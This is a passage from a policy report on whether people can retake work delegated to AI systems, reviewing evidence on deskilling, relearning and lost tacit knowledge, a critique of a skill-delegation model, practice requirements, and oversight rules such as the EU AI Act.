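|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since Budzyń's team tested them while they were still using AI on other days. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The AI had also not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

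In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues observed a Yokohama hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely for doctors who keep practising. They provide little evidence about doctors who stop doing the work for years, because they included no such doctors.

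### Pilots and people who stop practising

Airline pilots have long used automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The researchers removed different amounts of automation, graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

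This matters for AI because it mostly takes over mental work. However, Casner's team had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The sample was also small, with sixteen pilots in one type of simulator.

In a larger study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flying experience did (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). Workers with many years of service may therefore be less ready to take over from automation than their experience suggests. But the study did not assign pilots to practise more or less, and those who choose to fly by hand may be better at it to begin with.

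Psychologists have also measured how much skill people lose when they stop using it altogether. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss within a day of training, but an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A person who had been average at the end of training would by then score below about 92% of the original group. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

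Those averages probably overstate the risk for experienced professionals. Many of the experiments briefly taught people an unfamiliar task and then stopped all practice, whereas an accountant or a doctor may have done the work for decades and usually keeps doing parts of it. A 2020 review of safety-critical professions, cited by Gan and Gan, found that skill retention depends on the quality of the original training, on refresher training and on the complexity of the task. The rate of decay will therefore vary among the jobs that AI systems take over.

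### Students who learned less

The best-known experiment on AI and skill measured learning, though writers often cite it as evidence of skill loss. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised it and took an exam without any help. During practice, some pupils used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window (GPT Base), while others used a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer (GPT Tutor). A control group had only their books and notes.

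Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. Many of the GPT Base pupils had asked it for answers and copied them.

The pupils with GPT Base learned less from the same lesson than pupils who worked through the problems themselves, but they did not forget maths they already knew. This matters for a phase-out because someone who never learned a skill has no old skill to regain. Encouragingly, the pupils with GPT Tutor learned as much as the control group, though their large advantage in practice had disappeared by the exam.

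*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults who could already do the task. In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped almost twice as many.

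Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected people. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because even people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

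| How people said they had used the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved after it was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

These groups did about equally well before they had the AI, but people chose how to use it, so the more determined ones may have avoided asking for answers. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so the lower scores probably reflect less practice on the harder problems and less willingness to try. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once the help was gone. People whose jobs depended on the answers might try harder.

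Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Here too, the difference may arise because weaker solvers asked for help more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. The paper concludes that the recent experiments alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

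Longer studies are starting to appear. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less. The study was observational and relied on some problems being easier than others to hand to an AI.

The largest gap in the evidence is in professional training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, which show that AI helps these doctors find more adenomas while it is switched on. The trials do not show how well doctors who trained with AI perform without it, and the review calls that question the priority for future research. The less experienced doctors in Pedersen's study did no worse after losing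 the AI, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before first using it, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after losing it.

### Relearning is faster than learning

A person who can no longer do a task may still remember enough to relearn it quickly. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this on himself in the 1880s. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed himself relearning them. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. Psychologists call this reduction savings.

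Earlier training shortens relearning much more when people have practised a skill thoroughly. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker published an experiment in which people trained for several weeks on a simulator, flying an aircraft towards a target on a radar screen. Those who returned only after two years had lost very little skill, and they regained most of what they had lost within the first few minutes of practice.

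Knowledge can last even longer. Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier, most of whom had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then stayed roughly level for about another 25. People who had taken more courses and earned better grades kept more. Bahrick compared people of different ages instead of following the same people for 50 years, but he adjusted for how much Spanish each had originally learned.

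The Finnish accountants' two-year recovery seems slow by comparison, but some of them were learning the harder parts for the first time. A job can also change while it is automated, so an accountant who returns to tax work after ten years can relearn the old rules quickly but has to learn the new ones from the beginning.

A government planning to withdraw an AI system would therefore need to know how many staff can do the work now and how many once did it well. In the invented firm with 5% turnover, 60 former experts would remain after ten years. They might be ready to do the work again within weeks, and could then teach the other 40.

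### When an organisation loses its teachers

Some knowledge disappears when the last experienced people leave, because they never wrote it down and perhaps could not have. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based partly on interviews with American bomb designers. The laboratories had drawings, equations and computer programs, but the programs simplified the physics, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. New designers acquired that judgement over years of working beside experienced ones and comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests.

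MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if countries stopped designing and testing them for so long that the last experienced designers died. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent a good deal, even with the documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite early bomb programmes that took years despite help from existing designs. Britain took more than five years to build and test its first bomb, although some of its leading scientists had worked on the American one. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from a spy, but still needed four years after the war to build its own.

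Those delays don't measure missing know-how alone, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. In an American experiment in the 1960s, a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. They never had to build it, and experienced designers told them how their imagined tests would have turned out. Even so, the experiment showed that capable newcomers can recover a lot of lost knowledge when they know that a solution exists.

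A manufacturing process can depend on something its own workers don't know about. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process had survived and nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an impurity essential to the result, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known about the impurity either, so even their complete instructions would have left it out.

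The restart of production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, went better because some of the people who knew how to build it were still alive. The Pentagon had not bought new Stingers for about 18 years when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and demand soared. Wes Kremer, then president of the manufacturer, Raytheon, told Defense One in 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. Workers also retrieved old test equipment from warehouses. The US Army ordered new missiles in May 2022 but did not expect deliveries until 2026.

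Lost skill was not the only cause of that delay. Some electronic parts were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign sections of the missile. A small amount of production for foreign customers had also preserved some knowledge. Still, Raytheon was lucky with the timing, because if the war had begun 15 years later, many of those retired workers would have been dead or too frail to teach.

Organisations that hand work to an AI system face a similar deadline, which depends on the age of the last people who did the work themselves. An AI system can leave a detailed record of its inputs and outputs, which gives these organisations an advantage over the makers of Fogbank, just as old client files helped the Finnish accountants. Such records would be less useful when the right answer depends on judgement.

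### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to capture the loss and recovery of skill in a mathematical model. They conclude that people's abilities could collapse once AI becomes good enough, and that the loss would be practically irreversible. In the model, H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to this equation:

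dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign describes learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. Learning slows as they approach full competence, because 1 − H shrinks. Existing skill, H, speeds learning, since someone who knows algebra will learn calculus faster than someone who does not. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning through education or training. The learning rate α sets the overall speed. The last part, βHD, describes forgetting at a rate β. People forget faster when they delegate more, and they can only lose skill they have.

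The simulations use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03. At these values, a person with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of the work gains about 0.007 from practice per time step and loses about 0.002, so skill rises slightly. If the same person delegates half the work, the gain falls to 0.004 and the loss rises to 0.012, so skill declines.

A second equation determines how much people choose to delegate:

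dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when many others are already delegating. γ and δ, respectively, set the speed of these two effects. Delegation lowers H, which widens the gap between K and H and encourages more delegation.

#### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps for 50 different values of K. With K below 0.80, average human skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. When they varied the other settings, the threshold moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

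The threshold depends partly on the simulated people's initial skill and how much they delegate. They start out delegating 10% of their work, with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. When Park and colleagues start the equations at a skill of 0.95 with 2% delegation, and leave out random variation between people, skill stays near 1 until K reaches 1. The 0.85 threshold would therefore not apply to a highly skilled profession that had barely begun to delegate.

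K is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-3.5 had a K of 0.57, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. But an exam score is a poor guide to how well a system does a whole job, and Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. If the figures carried over directly to real work, AI would have crossed the threshold years ago.

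#### What a ban does in the model

Park and colleagues write that once skill is close to zero, even removing the AI completely cannot restore it. Their own equation contradicts this. If a ban forces D to zero, the forgetting term disappears and leaves

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Both brackets are positive whenever H is below 1, so skill rises from any starting level, including zero. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a skill of H₀ to H₁:

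t = [ln((H₁ + ε)/(1 − H₁)) − ln((H₀ + ε)/(1 − H₀))] / (α(1 + ε))

With ε = 0.01, skill takes about 4.6/α to rise from 0 to 0.5, and about 2.2/α to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The early stage is slow because people have almost nothing to build on, but learning speeds up as they improve. Skill would stay at zero for ever only if it had fallen to exactly zero and nobody could learn from scratch (ε = 0).

The paper gives conflicting figures for how long people take to regain skill. Its supplement gives about 2,000 steps for skill to rise from 0 to 0.5 with α = 0.05, but the equation gives about 92. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at their slow initial speed. The main text gives 77.8 steps, which agrees with the equation if people start from a skill of 0.01.

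Converting steps into years requires a value for α, and the paper uses three very different ones.

| Value of α | Where Park and colleagues use it | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Fits to studies of skill loss | 4.6 units of time | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 92 | 43 |
| 0.013 | Fit to international school test scores | 352 | 167 |

A unit of time may be a session, a week or a month in the first row, and in the second it is a simulation step with no fixed length. If the unit in the last row is a year, recovery would take centuries, as Park and colleagues warn. With other values it could take weeks. A government can't use the model to estimate how long recovery would take until somebody measures α for the job in question.

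The trap exists only where people are free to delegate. Suppose human skill has fallen to 0.3 and K is 0.9. Each person does better by using the AI, so delegation grows and skill falls further. The same would happen if a government banned the AI but lifted the ban when skill had recovered only to 0.5. In the model, people voluntarily delegate less only when their skill exceeds the AI's by enough to offset the social pressure. With K at 0.9, a ban starting from zero skill would have to last at least 6.7/α, and if K were 1, no temporary ban would be long enough.

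That is a reason to doubt that a short pause would restore people's independence. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that a firm cannot easily give up AI while its competitors keep it. But it supports making a ban last, and doesn't suggest that a lasting ban would fail.

#### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate β to four cases: maths pupils, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and airline pilots. Each case gives only one figure for skill loss over one period, and a formula with one adjustable number can always match one figure. These fits also leave out the learning term, which determines recovery, so they do not test that part of the equation.

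Several of the model's figures do not measure skill loss. The 17% from Bastani's experiment is a difference between two groups of learners, but the model treats it as skill that pupils lost. For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do those tasks. For satellite navigation, it treats a correlation between use and memory as a decline of about 30%.

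Colonoscopy fits the calculation worst. The calculation treats the Polish doctors as having used AI continuously for 12 weeks, although they did 47% of their later examinations without it. With the learning term restored and α set to the paper's value of 1.0, that much unaided practice would limit the loss to about 4%, but the observed fall was 21%. Either the doctors learn much more slowly than the paper assumes, or something other than forgetting caused most of the fall.

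The main statistical test uses maths scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park and colleagues had no data on how much schoolwork pupils delegated, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. Their model fits the scores closely with three adjustable numbers, and it beats simpler formulas in a comparison that penalises extra adjustable numbers. But internet access is a weak stand-in for delegation, since a pupil with a phone may still do the maths unaided, and ChatGPT did not exist until the end of the period. The average score in developed countries fell by 28 points, and 17 of those were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause, and they describe the threshold as an untested hypothesis.

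The model also assumes that the speed of relearning doesn't depend on past skill. Somebody who has fallen from a skill of 0.9 to 0.1 relearns as slowly as a newcomer who has never been above 0.1, which contradicts the research on savings. The model's recovery times are therefore probably too long for former experts. They could be too short for newcomers, because ε, which represents training, stays at 0.01 even after everyone who could provide it has gone.

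## How can people be kept able to take work back?

If an organisation loses an AI system without warning, the only people who can take over that day are those who can already do the work, since training takes time to help. Gan and Gan illustrate how much skill the organisation would need beforehand. Suppose its staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the staff start with exactly the skill they need, they will have only 73% of it by the fourth period. To avoid falling below that level, they have to start with about 37% more than they need, since 1/0.9³ is about 1.37.

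A planned phase-out is easier because a government can announce the date and leave the AI running while people train, but somebody still has to be able to teach them.

### How much practice keeps a skill steady?

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to stop their skill from declining. It comes from a model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*:

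h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here h is the share of cases that a person works through instead of just approving the AI's answer, and π is the share of cases in which the AI fails. The learning rate φ is how much people learn from each failure they handle, and γ is the rate at which their skill erodes when they leave the work to the AI. Skill holds steady when learning, φπh, equals erosion, γ(1 − h). Solving for h gives the formula.

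Suppose γ = 0.02 and φ = 0.4. If the AI fails in 20% of cases, people must work through 0.02/(0.08 + 0.02), or 20%, of the cases themselves. If it fails in only 2%, they must work through 0.02/(0.008 + 0.02), or about 71%, because they have fewer failures to learn from while their skill erodes just as fast.

Bauer's own settings give even higher shares, from 75% for software development and audit to 92% for radiology. The result depends on π and on the ratio of φ to γ, which is 20 in the illustration and less than 1 in Bauer's radiology case. Nobody has measured this ratio for any profession. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, chose values that match published evidence only in rough size. Raising or lowering γ by half leaves the radiology figure between 85% and 94%, but that doesn't test the value of φ.

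The formula is also narrower than it may seem. Following it keeps skill at its present level, even if that level is too low. It applies only to workers who are less capable than the AI, because Singh and colleagues assume that better workers keep their skill without practice. It describes each person's work, so it does not show how many people an organisation needs.

### Do people learn only from the AI's failures?

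The required share rises steeply with reliability because the formula assumes that people learn nothing from a case the AI gets right. That is hard to believe as a general rule, since radiologists learned to read scans from ordinary cases long before AI existed. Bauer relaxes the assumption by adding a number κ, which measures how much a correct case teaches compared with a failure:

h = γ/(φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ)

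With γ and φ as in the illustration, the required shares are as follows.

| How much a correct case teaches (κ) | AI fails in 20% of cases | AI fails in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 20% | 71% |
| A tenth as much as a failure (0.1) | 15% | 30% |
| Half as much (0.5) | 8% | 9% |
| As much (1) | 5% | 5% |

Even a little learning from ordinary cases removes most of the problem in this example. Bauer's radiology figure falls less, from 92% to 67% when κ is 0.5.

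Bauer thinks κ is close to zero and cites an experiment on reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. This shows how readily people defer to an AI, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking its suggestions.

The value of κ probably depends on how an organisation arranges the work. People learn very little from clicking "approve" all day, but they get practice and feedback from every case if they write down an answer before seeing the AI's and later find out which was right. Singh and colleagues mention hospital protocols of this kind, and report that the oil company Shell requires junior staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. They also consider other assumptions about learning, including one where people learn from watching a working AI and the required share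 doesn't rise with reliability.

### Why firms may let the skill go

In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that involves a worker less capable than the AI in a task loses some output now but gains a more skilled worker later. If its workers cannot leave, the firm values their skill only for the times when the AI fails. It therefore gives them less practice as the AI becomes more reliable, although according to the formula they need more.

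Workers can usually leave, and they take their skill with them. In an example from Singh and colleagues, two identical firms hire from the same pool of workers, but one keeps its staff fully involved while the other leaves everything to the AI. When the workers later choose again between the firms, the second firm benefits from skill it did not pay for and earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 at the first.

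Mobility can also lead firms to invest more in workers' skills. People who want to learn prefer jobs that build their skill, so a firm that can't offer higher pay may attract them by offering more practice. Singh and colleagues prove that mobility reduces investment only for some workers, and only when the skill a job would give them has little effect on which job they choose. But a firm that competes for staff by offering practice gives the most to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, whereas a firm that only wants a fallback gives the most to its weakest workers. The model covers only two periods and uses no data, so it can't show which effect is stronger in real labour markets.

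A firm may also let its staff lose skill even if it would have to pay for all the harm from missed errors. Gan and Gan simulate organisations in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. With the weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75% when the checker first fails. With the best checker, it catches 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because it has stopped giving its staff routine practice. Stopping practice is the cheapest policy because failures are rare and the organisation starts retraining as soon as one begins. An organisation that bears only part of the harm maintains even less skill.

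A firm also needs far fewer people to cover for an AI's failures than to replace it. If the AI fails in 2% of cases, the firm needs enough people to handle 2% of the work. After a phase-out, people would have to do all of it, which is 50 times as much. A firm has little reason to pay for that much spare capacity, especially if a ban would hit its competitors equally hard. A government that wants people to be able to take the work back will probably have to pay for this capacity or require firms to keep it.

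### Could liability or insurance reveal who has kept the skill?

Clients struggle to tell which firms have kept their skill, because AI makes everybody's work look good. Bauer suggests that a promise to pay damages could show them. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of jobs. One firm's staff catch 80% of these errors and another's catch 20%, and clients can prove half of the errors that get through. If both firms promised €10,000 for each proven error, the promise would cost the skilled firm an average of €100 a job and the unskilled firm €400. If clients will pay €200 extra for work that comes with the promise, only the skilled firm would gain by making it.

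English courts can refuse to enforce a firm's promise to pay damages that are out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. The promise is also worthless beyond what the firm can pay. In Bauer's calculations, such a promise never works for individual social workers, because a failure in child protection can do far more harm than they could compensate for. It also fails in Britain's National Health Service, where, as Bauer describes it, a shared fund pays the claims without charging each provider according to its own risk.

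Insurance lets a firm make a larger promise, but it can hide the difference in skill between firms. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, works out when this happens. In the invented example, suppose an insurer covers 90% of the damages and charges both firms the same €225 premium per job because it cannot tell them apart. The promise now costs the skilled firm €235 and the unskilled one €265, which shrinks the gap from €300 to €30. With insurance, each firm could promise ten times as much, but that would only restore the €300 gap.

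The insurer could restore the difference by inspecting training records, emergency drills and staff rosters and setting premiums to match. But in Bauer's model an insurer acting alone has no reason to do this, because it would pay for the inspections while skilled firms and their clients got the benefit. Insurance without inspections also weakens the incentive to stay skilled, since skill now saves the firm only €30 a job.

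Even a perfect system of promises and inspections would mostly show whether a firm can catch an AI's errors while the AI is running. A firm with five excellent reviewers might have a spotless record and still be unable to do even a hundredth of the work without the AI.

### What pilots, reactor operators, the navy and banks do

In 2013 the FAA encouraged American airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training, because constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept this skill and could not easily find out how often they flew by hand. A separate rule requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

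American rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. Gan and Gan report that an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators also take a practical test every year and practise handling specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

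In the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) unnecessary, the US Naval Academy dropped its full course in it. The academy brought back brief lessons in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The gap was short enough that officers who had learned the older method were probably still serving. But a few hours of lessons are a modest safeguard, and they do not show that a graduate could navigate a ship this way in bad weather.

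Financial firms in the European Union have to plan for the loss of a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology services they buy from other companies, which would normally include an AI model that a bank rents. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must assess whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also have an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm records in a register for regulators how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it could bring the service back in-house.

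| Who | What they must do or learn | Evidence that people can do the work unaided |
|---|---|---|
| US airline pilots | Recent take-offs and landings, with manual flying encouraged | Weak, because in 2016 nobody was counting manual flying |
| US reactor operators | A minimum number of shifts | Strong, from a practical test every year |
| US naval officers | Brief lessons in celestial navigation | Weak, because the lessons are so short |
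| EU financial firms | Exit plans and assessments of how replaceable a supplier is | None required, because the replacement can be another supplier or the firm's own software |

None of these rules requires a test of whether people could do the work at the volume an AI system handles. Pilots, navigators and reactor operators hardly need such a test, because each crew runs one aircraft, ship or reactor with or without automation. A bank that uses AI to check millions of payments does need one, yet under the Digital Operational Resilience Act it can have a well-tested exit plan without employing anyone who could check a payment by hand.

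A volume test doesn't have to be expensive, because a sample is enough to measure how fast and accurately people work. The imaginary housing-benefit agency from earlier in the report receives 5,000 applications each working day and assumes a caseworker can decide ten a day. It could regularly give its caseworkers a random sample to decide without the AI, time them, and have independent experts check their decisions. If they decided only five a day, the agency would need 1,000 caseworkers to take the work back instead of 500.

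Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in such samples so that there are enough to measure what share people catch. A small test, with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, could show an organisation whether its staff were far below the required standard, but it could easily miss a small decline since the previous test. A sample would also miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage of desks or an overloaded records system.

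### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under *Article 14*, people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on an AI's answers. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

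Neither article requires anyone to be able to do the system's work. Gan and Gan point out that the act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when the AI does the routine work. The act comes closest to requiring people who can do the work in a rule on remote biometric identification, which covers systems that recognise people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although exceptions are possible for police and border authorities. But confirming a match the system has found is much easier than finding a face in a crowd.

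The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, so the act would cover the housing-benefit agency. Its 60 caseworkers might be able to understand the AI, overrule it and switch it off. If they switched it off, they could decide 600 applications a day and would leave another 4,400 waiting. The agency could satisfy the oversight duty and still have no workable way to run without the AI.

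Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The new date for uses on this list is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### What does practice cost?

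If an AI does a job better than people, somebody may be worse off each time a person does it for practice. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was 3.2 percentage points lower after they lost the AI. If that difference is real, doing a fifth of examinations without AI would mean missing polyps in about 6 more patients per 1,000, and doing 71% without it would mean missing them in about 23 more. Few hospitals could justify doing 71% without AI as a precaution against losing it one day.

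Some kinds of practice avoid this harm. A radiologist can read a scan first and let the AI check it afterwards, so the patient benefits from both, though this takes the radiologist's time. Simulators and exercises do not involve patients. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that medical students learned specific skills better from deliberate practice in simulators than from traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases that people meet in routine work.

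Many functions don't need practised people in reserve. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be small or even zero if an organisation can safely delay the decision, suspend the service, or get help from elsewhere in time. A company can wait for its newsletter slogans, and the Finnish accountants corrected their tax reports months late. The case for regular practice is strongest where an interruption would soon do serious harm and people would need a long time to relearn the work.

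An organisation can also accept worse service for a while. In Gan and Gan's simulation, staff caught only 21.5% of errors when the best checker failed. They could catch 50.6% by being more suspicious, but they then wrongly flagged 20% of sound cases instead of 5%. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors without being more suspicious would have added about 15% to costs at the organisation with the best checker, and nothing at those with weaker ones. These results come from a model, but they suggest that a modest minimum standard of skill need not be ruinous.

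For a planned phase-out, the cheapest option may be to keep enough skilled people to train the rest. The benefits agency would pay £20 million a year for 500 caseworkers, but it already pays £2.4 million for the 60 who hear appeals. If each of them could train four recruits in six months, the agency would have 300 caseworkers by then and could train the other 200 in the next six months. This works only if the AI keeps deciding applications for that year and the 60 have stayed good at deciding cases without it.

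### A second AI system in reserve

Another AI system would usually be a much cheaper reserve than a full human workforce. The benefits agency might pay £500,000 a year to keep a second system connected, secure and up to date with the rules, compared with £17.6 million for 440 more caseworkers. The £500,000 is a guess, but even ten times that would be far less than the caseworkers would cost. The agency could also test the second system at full volume by letting it decide a whole day's applications.

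The two systems might fail together, however, as the NATS flight-plan system and its backup did. Bauer cites research showing that AI systems built on the same models tend to make related errors. The reserve is therefore more useful if it uses a different model. It also helps if the reserve comes from a different company, in case the first supplier goes bankrupt or loses its licence.

A second system may also make it less worthwhile to keep people in practice. In Gan and Gan's model, extra human skill usually prevents fewer errors when the automated checking is better, so the organisation invests less in that skill. A reserve AI that takes over whenever the first one fails would probably have a similar effect. The benefits agency might then sensibly stop training its caseworkers to decide applications. It would be well protected against the loss of either system, but badly prepared if parliament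 decided that officials should make the decisions themselves.
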